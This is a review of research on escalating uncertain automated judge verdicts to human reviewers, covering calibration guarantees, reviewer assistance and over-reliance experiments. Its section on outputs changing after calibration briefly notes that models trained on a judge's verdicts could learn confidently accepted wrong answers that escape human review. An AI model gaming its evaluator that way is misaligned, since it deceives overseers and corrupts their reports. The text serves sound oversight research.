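Suppose a machine is 95% accurate on the 80% of cases where it is confident and 70% accurate on the other 20%, which makes it 90% accurate overall. If reviewers are 78% accurate on those less confident cases, escalating them adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 percentage points, raising overall accuracy to 91.6%. If reviewers are only 66% accurate on them, escalation lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points to 89.2%.

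The formula doesn't include reviewers' accuracy on the other 80% of cases, so people who are less accurate than the machine overall can still improve on its results. This happened in a Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). On the 15% of cases sent to people, they scored 71.3% and the machine scored 60.5%.

Complementarity also requires the combined system to be more accurate than people working alone. The gain over people alone is (1 − e) × (M₁ − H₁), where H₁ is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases the machine keeps. If the reviewers in the example would get 97% of those cases right, they would score 93.2% by judging every case themselves. Escalation, at 91.6%, would then save labour but be 1.6 percentage points less accurate.

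### Two conditions for a gain

The machine's confidence must track its accuracy. If the confidence scores in the example were unrelated to its accuracy, the fifth of cases that were escalated would be no harder than the rest, and the machine would get 90% of them right. Sending those cases to reviewers who are 78% accurate would lower overall accuracy to 87.6%.

Escalation needs confidence scores that are lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which cases to escalate. Researchers usually measure how well scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores that do no better than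 chance have an AUROC of 0.5.

People and the machine must also make their errors on different cases. Sending a case to a reviewer changes the number of correct verdicts only when exactly one of the two is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) define the opportunity as the share of cases where the person is right and the machine is wrong, and the risk as the share where the machine is right and the person is wrong. A perfect router, which picks the correct source whenever there is one, is more accurate than the better of the two sources by the smaller of these two shares.

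They measured both on 3,957 items from eight safety-related datasets, using the most common answer from three raters. People scored 62.5% and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. People also complemented either model better than a second model did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. (The opportunity can never exceed the machine's error rate, and Shi and colleagues selected datasets that models found hard, so it would be smaller on easier work.)

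On average, real routers achieved none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing, the best routing policy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Even this overstates the routers' performance, because the researchers picked the best policy for each combination by its test results. Weak confidence signals are one likely reason for the shortfall. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

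In principle, it can help to predict human accuracy as well as the machine's. Suppose the escalated cases in the first example are half slang, where reviewers are 90% accurate, and half technical claims, where they are 66% accurate. The machine is 70% accurate on both. Escalating all of these cases gives 91.6% overall accuracy, as before. Escalating only the slang gives 92.0% with half the human work. A threshold on the machine's confidence can't separate the two kinds of case, because the machine is equally unsure about both. Learning to defer could, but it needs enough human ratings to learn where people do well.

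### Trust or Escalate

The formula does not determine where to set the threshold. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), judges pick the better of two answers. The paper sets the threshold so that when a judge gives a verdict, it agrees with people's at a rate the user specifies.

Deciding which cases to escalate requires a usable confidence score, and the probability a model assigns to its own verdict tends to be too high. A method called simulated annotators shows the judge a few past choices by one human annotator and asks it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. The method repeats this with examples from other annotators, typically five in all, and averages the probabilities. If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70.

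With GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. The name may overstate what the method does, because most of the improvement on this benchmark didn't depend on imitating anyone's preferences. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with random ones, the gap still fell to 0.113 and AUROC rose to 0.71.

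The threshold comes from a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human labels:

1. Start with a very high threshold, so that the judge accepts only its most confident verdicts.
2. Count the accepted verdicts and how many of them disagree with the human label.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat, stopping before the bound exceeds the permitted rate.

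Suppose the user permits 10% disagreement and wants 90% confidence in the result. If 200 of the judge's verdicts are accepted at some threshold and people disagree with 12 of them, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so the search continues. If a lower threshold admits 300 verdicts with 25 disagreements, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper bound is about 10.8%, so the search stops and keeps the previous threshold.

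The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets one might draw, the accepted verdicts on new cases will agree with the majority of annotators at least 90% of the time. That rate is an average, so agreement could be much lower on a particular topic or language. The majority can also be wrong, and the guarantee does not specify how many verdicts the judge will accept.

To accept more cases, Jung and colleagues arranged the judges in a cascade. A small model, Mistral-7B, evaluates each case first. The cases it declines go to GPT-3.5, and those GPT-3.5 declines go to GPT-4. They ran each test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

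| Dataset | Target agreement | GPT-4 judging everything | Share of cases the cascade judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 79% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot replies) | 85% | 78% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (mixed tasks) | 80% | 63% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

On TL;DR, two simpler rules met the target in fewer than half of runs. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 90% met it in 42%, and choosing the threshold by the observed disagreement rate, without the bound, met it in 47.5%. The second result is unsurprising because that rule leaves no margin below the limit.

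Despite the title, this system never escalates a case to a person. The cases that GPT-4 declines stay unjudged, and on TL;DR they are 44% of the total. A developer could send them to people, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the result, and those cases are hard for people too. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each pair in a sample from ChatArena. On average, 90% of them chose the majority answer on pairs the judges accepted, and 82% on pairs the judges declined. This is some evidence that the judges abstain for sensible reasons. It also means that reviewers are less reliable on the cases they would receive, so H₂ in the gain formula has to be measured on declined cases, not taken from reviewers' general record.

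### Successors from 2026

The judges in that work are now old, but the calibration procedure works with any judge, and later researchers have modified parts of it. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses one source of confident errors, the tendency of some judges to favour whichever answer comes first. It asks the judge about each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, which correctly marks the case as uncertain. On the MT-Bench benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached an AUROC of 0.78 with this method, against 0.60 with simulated annotators, and needed two runs per pair instead of five. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

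SCOPE also uses a looser calibration rule than *Trust or Escalate*. With a 10% error limit, SCOPE would allow nine errors among 100 accepted calibration verdicts, whereas *Trust or Escalate*, at 90% confidence, would allow five. The looser rule accepts more cases, but it guarantees only that the error rate will stay within the limit on average across calibration sets. The measured error rates averaged 9.7 to 9.9% over 1,000 splits, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%. A developer who calibrates once and deploys the result may prefer the stricter rule.

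At that 10% limit, the judges accepted from 25% of cases (the smallest judge on MT-Bench) to 98% (a larger one on RewardBench). The human workload can therefore differ greatly between tasks with the same nominal error rate.

How well a judge's confidence predicts human agreement can also depend on the format of the question. When a judge must pick the best of ten answers, it spreads its probability over all ten, and a high score becomes a poorer sign that people would agree. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the one-stage method then met an 81% agreement target in only 48 to 79% of runs, rather than the intended 90%. In the paper's two-stage method, the judge first draws up a shortlist that contains the human favourite at least 90% of the time, then picks from it only if its preferred answer is far enough ahead. This method met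 the target in 90 to 97% of runs and also accepted more cases. The combined guarantee assumes that shortlists are no less reliable when the judge is confident, which the researchers checked only by experiment.

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, a search may resolve the case without a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it searches the web and judges again, using a second threshold. If it is still unsure, it abstains and the system marks the case for human review, which the researchers didn't carry out. With one judge and a 20% error limit, about 45% of questions from the TriviaQA benchmark needed no search. The paper's proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs and keeps the one that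 accepts the most cases. The paper also reports a more conservative version that corrects for trying many pairs.

The guarantees of these three methods establish which verdicts a machine can keep. None of the methods measures what happens after a person receives a case, and the value of human review still depends on H₂ − M₂.

### Routing preference labels

Developers face a similar choice when they collect preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. They use these labels to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, treats the choice as a routing problem, in which some pairs go to people and the rest to a language model. Because the aim is to train a better model, a human label is worth more when it corrects a repeated mistake than when it settles an isolated close call.

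*RLTHF* (2025) offers one way to choose the pairs. A reward model learns from the language model's labels, and the method then looks for labels that fit badly with what the reward model learned. It reverses the worst-fitting labels without human review, because they contradict the learned pattern so strongly. Human annotation starts with the labels that fit less badly, which are more ambiguous. This saves effort if the learned pattern is right. But if the language model usually prefers long answers, the method could reverse a correct label that favours a short one, and no person would see it.

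People and language models can also work together on a single label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test in which language models working alone matched human-verified labels 63 to 75% of the time, and people working without language models matched them 76 to 81% of the time. Language models guided by human curation reached 77 to 87%, and 84 to 93% when they could also draw on similar examples that people had labelled. The test may favour methods that resemble the project's own annotation process, because that process produced the verified labels.

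### Confident errors

In the first example, the machine keeps 80% of cases and is wrong on 5% of those. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, that makes 400 confident errors, or 4% of all outputs, that never reach a person. Reviewers who are 78% accurate leave another 440 errors among the 2,000 escalated cases. Better reviewers could remove the 440, but even perfect ones would leave the 400, so accuracy can't exceed 96%.

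Reviewers cannot tell from the escalation queue whether confident errors have become more common. Suppose the machine's accuracy on the cases it does not escalate falls from 95% to 85% while its confidence scores stay the same. Reviewers would still receive 2,000 cases of the usual difficulty, but overall accuracy would fall from 91.6% to 83.6%.

Asking several judges and escalating when they disagree only partly solves this, because judges can make the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges and three people scored how comprehensive the models' legal reasoning was. The judges agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. That average is itself an unreliable standard, because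 the people agreed so little. Still, a system that escalated only when these judges disagreed would have treated agreement that came from shared habits as a sign that a case didn't need human review.

Escalation therefore needs an audit sample beside it, drawn at random from the verdicts the machine keeps. If people rate 200 of those verdicts and find ten errors, the 95% interval for the confident error rate is about 2 to 9%. That is too wide to detect a small change, but a fall to 85% accuracy would produce about 30 errors and be obvious. (The stratified sampling described earlier can concentrate these ratings where they are most informative.)

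Some escalated cases need checking too. How often reviewers overrule the machine doesn't show whether they are helping, since they may be replacing right verdicts with wrong ones. Estimating H₂ and M₂ requires more trustworthy labels for a sample of escalated cases, for example from a panel of experts who haven't seen the machine's or the reviewer's verdict.

### Unequal costs and limited reviewers

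The gain formula counts every error equally, but letting a harmful output through may be much worse than blocking a harmless one. Suppose it is 20 times as bad. An output with a 5% chance of being harmful then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 if the machine passes it, and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if the machine blocks it. The machine is 95% confident that the output is harmless, but neither automatic decision is clearly better, so this is a good output to send to a person. An output with a 50% chance of being harmful is easier to decide automatically, because the expected loss is 0.5 for blocking it and 10 for passing it.

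A case is worth escalating when even the best automatic decision has a higher expected loss than human review, counting both the reviewer's likely errors and the reviewer's time. Sending people the cases where the evaluator's estimated probability is closest to 50% is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful.

A limit on the overall error rate can't capture this difference. If 1% of outputs are harmful, an evaluator that never flags anything would meet a 10% limit without escalating any cases. A developer who cares about misses should instead limit the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator passes without human review. This requires a calibration set with enough harmful examples.

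Another option is to assign a larger loss to misses during calibration. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses a framework that allows any measure of loss that has an upper limit and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The framework adds a safety margin equal to the largest possible loss divided by one more than the number of calibration cases. With 500 cases, the margin is 0.002 if the largest loss is 1 and 0.04 if it is 20, so weighting misses more heavily requires more human labels to keep the margin small.

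Reviewers' time limits how many cases can be escalated. At about 25 ratings an hour, the average speed in Jain and colleagues' experiment, rating 2,000 escalated cases once each would take 80 hours. If reviewers hurried and their accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, the gain from escalation would disappear. If they had time for only 1,000 cases, the developer should choose those where people have the largest advantage over the machine, weighted by how serious the errors are, even if other cases have lower confidence scores.

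Extra reviewer capacity also stops helping eventually. As the escalation threshold rises, the newly escalated cases are ones the machine judges more accurately than those escalated before. If the machine is 85% accurate on the next group and reviewers are 84% accurate, escalating that group slightly lowers overall accuracy.

A team of fixed size also can't always meet a fixed guarantee of agreement. In a test on ChatArena, Jung and colleagues raised the target agreement from 80% to 90%, and the share of cases the cascade declined to judge rose from 28% to 68%. If people had to judge those cases, their work would more than double. A developer who can't add reviewers has to accept whatever error rate their capacity allows or leave some cases undecided.

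### When outputs change after calibration

All these guarantees assume that new cases and the calibration set are drawn at random from the same pool. A new model, a different group of users or an edited judge prompt can break that assumption.

Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although at an 85% target it judged 55% of cases rather than 63%. This is encouraging for routine model updates, but all the chatbots came from the same dataset, and none had learned to please the judge. Badshah and colleagues warn in *SCOPE* that strategic behaviour by models could weaken the method's guarantee. Training a model on a judge's verdicts is a particular danger because it rewards wrong answers that the judge confidently accepts, and the system doesn't send those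 answers to people.

A sudden change in the share of escalated cases is an easily monitored sign that the outputs have changed, but confident errors can multiply while the share stays steady. After any substantial change, the developer therefore needs fresh human ratings of verdicts the machine has accepted. By the stricter rule from *Trust or Escalate*, 100 such ratings with no more than five disagreements would support a 10% limit on disagreement at 90% confidence. With six or more, the developer would need to collect more ratings or set a stricter threshold, which would send more cases to reviewers.

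## Experiments on combining people with automated raters

Only an experiment can show whether people judge escalated cases better than the automated rater does. Experimenters have also given people the automated rater's help on those cases. This can make reviewers more accurate, but it can also lead them to repeat the automated rater's mistakes.

### What usually happens when people and AI work together

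*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together on the same task, such as identifying birds in photographs or spotting fake hotel reviews. The paper compares results using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary).

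On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two parties alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second baseline is slightly too demanding, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be partly due to luck.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That is plausible, but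 comparing different experiments can't establish it.

Judging AI outputs usually means choosing from a fixed set of labels, and on such tasks people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.27. However, in more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about machine advice but provides very little evidence about escalation.

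Most of the AI systems in that analysis were older predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Experiments that divided the work had better results, though the division may not have been the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the finer details deserve some caution.

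### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested escalation in the unfavourable case, where the machine is more accurate than the people. Their 1,918 test sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

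The automated rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations. It rates a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects relevant quotes, word for word, from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It rates the sentence accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

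The team ran this process 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs that broke the required format, and took the most common rating as the verdict. The machine's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 33 runs remained and 20 rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The reviewers in the first wave were 475 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, while the machine scored 87.7%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which is also below the machine.)

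The team then sent people only the 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) on which the machine's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these sentences, discussed earlier, the human majority scored 71.3% and the machine 60.5%. By the gain formula, escalating them should add 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, and overall accuracy did rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

That is about 30 more sentences rated correctly out of 1,918. At the first wave's average speed, rating the 280 sentences 5.5 times each takes about 61 hours, or roughly two hours of human work for each extra sentence rated correctly. The machine made about 125 errors on the sentences it kept, so even perfect reviewers of the other 280 could only have raised overall accuracy to 93.5%.

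In a later wave, reviewers saw the machine's search results and selected quotes beside each sentence, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 points better than the machine. The formula gives a gain of 3.5 points over automation alone, and Jain and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91.3%. People seemed to do better with the machine's help, even though it was less accurate than unaided people on these sentences.

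### Evidence without a verdict

The team had chosen that display by comparing nine forms of assistance. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the machine's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row.

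| What reviewers saw | Machine's verdict right | Machine's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Reviewers who saw everything except the confidence score did best when the machine judged a sentence correctly, but far worse than unaided reviewers when it misjudged one, which is over-reliance. Adding the confidence score to this display did not prevent it. Showing only the overall verdict and the confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy on the machine's errors too, but chance could explain that drop.

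Search results and quotes were the only form of assistance that helped reviewers when the machine was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that the machine can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, as Jain and colleagues point out. A reviewer who sees only the evidence can still draw the right conclusion.

Two other displays seemed to have little effect. One showed search results without the selected quotes. The other showed a debate, with one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, and many reviewers may have ignored it.

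Showing evidence improved accuracy by roughly six points, 4.8 of which came from sentences the machine had already judged correctly. Accuracy on the machine's errors rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Evidence mainly stopped reviewers from overruling correct verdicts that they hadn't seen. That is useful in an escalation system, but it is different from helping people catch the machine's mistakes.

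The harm is also better established than the benefit. The overall improvement from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, so a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 43 tries if evidence had no effect. With nine forms of assistance compared against the same unaided group, one such result is not very surprising, and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The over-reliance caused by showing reasoning and verdicts together had a p-value below 0.001 and would remain significant after that correction.

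The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on the sentences the machine had got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without it), but raters who saw the machine's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much with or without the bonus. All forms of assistance also made raters slower. Search results alone slowed them most, perhaps because raters had to read through them with no guide to which parts mattered.

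### How much of the gain came from assistance?

Adding evidence appeared to raise the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%, but not all of that gain can be due to the evidence, because the reviewers had also changed. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the assisted ratings came from a wave open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of those reviewers had already practised the task.

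A third wave allows a fairer comparison because the team launched the unaided and assisted conditions together and used the same experienced pool for both. In each row of the table, people decided the same 280 sentences by majority vote and the machine decided the rest.

| Wave and assistance | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| First wave, unaided | 89.3% |
| Intermediate wave, search results and quotes | 91.3% |
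| Third wave, unaided | 90.3% |
| Third wave, search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Third wave, reasoning and verdicts added | 89.3% |
| Third wave, confidence score also added | 88.9% |

Among these practised reviewers, evidence added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The second wave, which used ten separate groups, suggests a larger effect for less practised people. Evidence improved their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences by 6.0 points, or 0.9 points across the whole set (0.146 × 6.0). Assistance therefore probably accounts for between a tenth and a half of the two-point gain. This range is rough because the 0.9 comes from individual ratings and might be different for majority votes. The third wave also had fewer ratings per sentence, which may partly explain why its evidence group didn't reach 91.3%.

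Practice seems to account for much of the rest. Reviewers working without help had an individual accuracy of 75.1% across all the sentences in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. Some of these people had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams, and weaker raters may have dropped out. As reviewers improved, the fullest display became a hindrance, reducing their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tests assistance on new reviewers can't assume it will still help them a few months later.

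Another weakness is that Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data to test it on. This probably exaggerates the benefit of escalation a little. But many cutoffs below 0.74 gave some gain, and the third wave's fresh ratings beat automation at the same cutoff. The basic finding, that people were more accurate than this machine where it was unsure, is more secure than the finding about evidence. Whether the same cutoff would work on new sentences remains untested.

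### Newer models and separate test data

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested rules for choosing between the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the majority vote of lay reviewers. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. The researchers set the rules' cutoffs on 40% of the data and measured accuracy on the remaining 952 items. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote 49.9%. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the rule was the best of several on the test data.

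People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those items. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rules used the model's answer for 93 to 99% of items. The study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points, so its result is compatible with a small benefit or none.

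Xu and colleagues also tried showing reviewers the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the items where it was least confident. Reviewers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The improvement was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Some reviewers focused on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct.

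When Shi and colleagues tested a similar method on safety-related tasks, the assistance made people worse at correcting the model. Reviewers saw three candidate answers in random order, without the model's confidence or ranking, so that they couldn't tell which answer it preferred. Overall human accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with assistance and 62.5% without. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Out of every 100 questions, Sonnet got about 35 wrong, and people could have corrected 13 of those without assistance but only seven with it. A modest improvement on the questions Sonnet got right nearly offset this loss in the overall score.

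The effect also appeared in a task much like real oversight, where people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Unaided reviewers recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for reviewers who saw the candidate answers. On a set of questions about lying by language models, when the model's top answer was wrong and another answer on the screen was right, only 11% of the reviewers who chose a listed answer picked the right one.

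Shi and colleagues also tested a routing rule that kept the model's answer unless the reviewer was more confident, but it did not undo this damage. On the questions the model got wrong, the combined system was still 7.2 points less accurate with assisted reviewers than with unaided ones. These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of reviewers could explain part of the gap. The assistant also lacked the web search that Sonnet had used on two of the eight datasets, and human accuracy fell by 26.3 points on one of those datasets. Assistance did help on some tasks, and it raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness.

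Together with the DeepMind results, these findings suggest that hiding the machine's preferred verdict is not enough if reviewers still see its candidate answers and the arguments for them. Neither Xu nor Shi and their colleagues tested showing reviewers the evidence alone.

Another approach is to divide a question into parts and ask people only about the parts where the model has low confidence. In Xu and colleagues' version, this raised accuracy on the model's least confident items by 25 points for questions about long documents and by 10 points for fact-checking. It did not improve accuracy on deception. The parts the model produced for that task covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

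Shi and colleagues changed the method to make the model explain how each part related to the overall question. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but people again corrected fewer of the model's errors. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so most reviewers were checking its answers rather than contributing their own. They also reported more confidence than unaided reviewers, so the routing rule chose their answers more often.

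### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

All these experiments count right and wrong verdicts. A code reviewer has the more open-ended job of finding and describing whatever is wrong with a program. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write such reviews of code produced by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and then compare several reviews of it. Because the contractors knew of at least one bug, they could tell which reviews had found it.

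The team then tested whether CriticGPT helped people. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewer could keep, edit or delete. Reviewers often deleted comments but added their own less often. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each review, then judged whether it covered every serious problem and whether it contained imaginary bugs or trivial complaints.

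Reviews by people using CriticGPT were more complete than those by unaided people, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by people alone.

A developer could also get fewer false alarms from CriticGPT by asking it for shorter reviews. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of its reviews and found that longer ones caught more real bugs but also invented more. The teams had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT reviews of similar completeness, mostly because people removed bad comments. Whether this reduction justifies 50 minutes of a programmer's time depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

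CriticGPT also found problems that people had missed. The team ran it on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it found a problem, a second person saw the answer with its criticism, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated answers called flawless without seeing criticism, this happened in 6% of cases. The comparison doesn't show how much reading the criticism helped, because the answers shown with criticism were only those in which CriticGPT had found a problem.

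Models have improved a lot since then, and the study used short pieces of code, unlike the long, multi-file work that agents now do. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether better reviews lead to better models, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the human ratings used for training.

### Agents and long documents

Before people can judge an agent's work, they have to understand a long record of what it did. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered questions about how an agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong. They got 93% right with a new interface and 80% with an existing dashboard, and were no slower with the new one. The test was very small and did not ask people to judge the agent's work, but it suggests that some of people's errors in reviewing agents come from the display.

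*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that supplies citations to people reviewing long documents, though the task did not involve AI outputs. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded, and a reviewer must check that the claim still meets a list of legal requirements. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided reviewers. They were also 24 to 34% faster, depending on the requirement, whereas DeepMind's fact-checkers became slower with assistance. This may be because a citation to a document the reviewer has to read anyway saves time, while a page of web results adds to the reading.

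People and an LLM judge together rated agents in commercial use more accurately than either did alone. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares how accurately an LLM judge, human reviewers, and reviewers working with the judge determined whether an agent had completed its task. For one agent, the judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. For another, the judge alone and people alone were each right 75.0% of the time, and the two together 81.7%.

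On the first agent's tasks, the judge and people made complementary errors, which make such a gain possible. The judge failed to recognise nearly half of the completed tasks. People recognised more of them, but almost half of the tasks they marked as completed had not been completed. Working together, they did better on both counts.

However, this was an observational study, and the combined reviews may have differed from the others in who did them or how long they took. The samples may also have been small. The first agent's percentages could have come from as few as 78 conversations, in which case the combination got 64 right and the judge alone got 59 right.

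## Experiments on showing reviewers the automated verdict first

In the most common design for human oversight, the automated evaluator labels an output and a person confirms or corrects the label. Developers like this design because agreeing with a label seems quicker than choosing one from scratch. But people who see a label first tend to shift their own judgement towards it, even when they are free to change it. If developers then use the corrected labels as reference ratings for the evaluator, they are partly testing it against itself.

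### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this design on 410 people recruited through Prolific, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during COVID-19. For each quote, annotators chose whichever labels applied from a list of 20, which included "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

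A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with quotes from a second set of conversations in Boston.

The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, while those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple comprehension checks.

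When annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them, compared with 40% when annotators worked unaided. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. All five annotators agreed on 38% of GPT-4's labels when the form already highlighted them, up from 8% when they worked unaided. Much of this agreement came from everyone having seen the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of reliable labels than developers usually assume.

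Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against the majority labels of people who worked unaided and, separately, against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. The table gives the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label | Scored against unaided people | Scored against assisted people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
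| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
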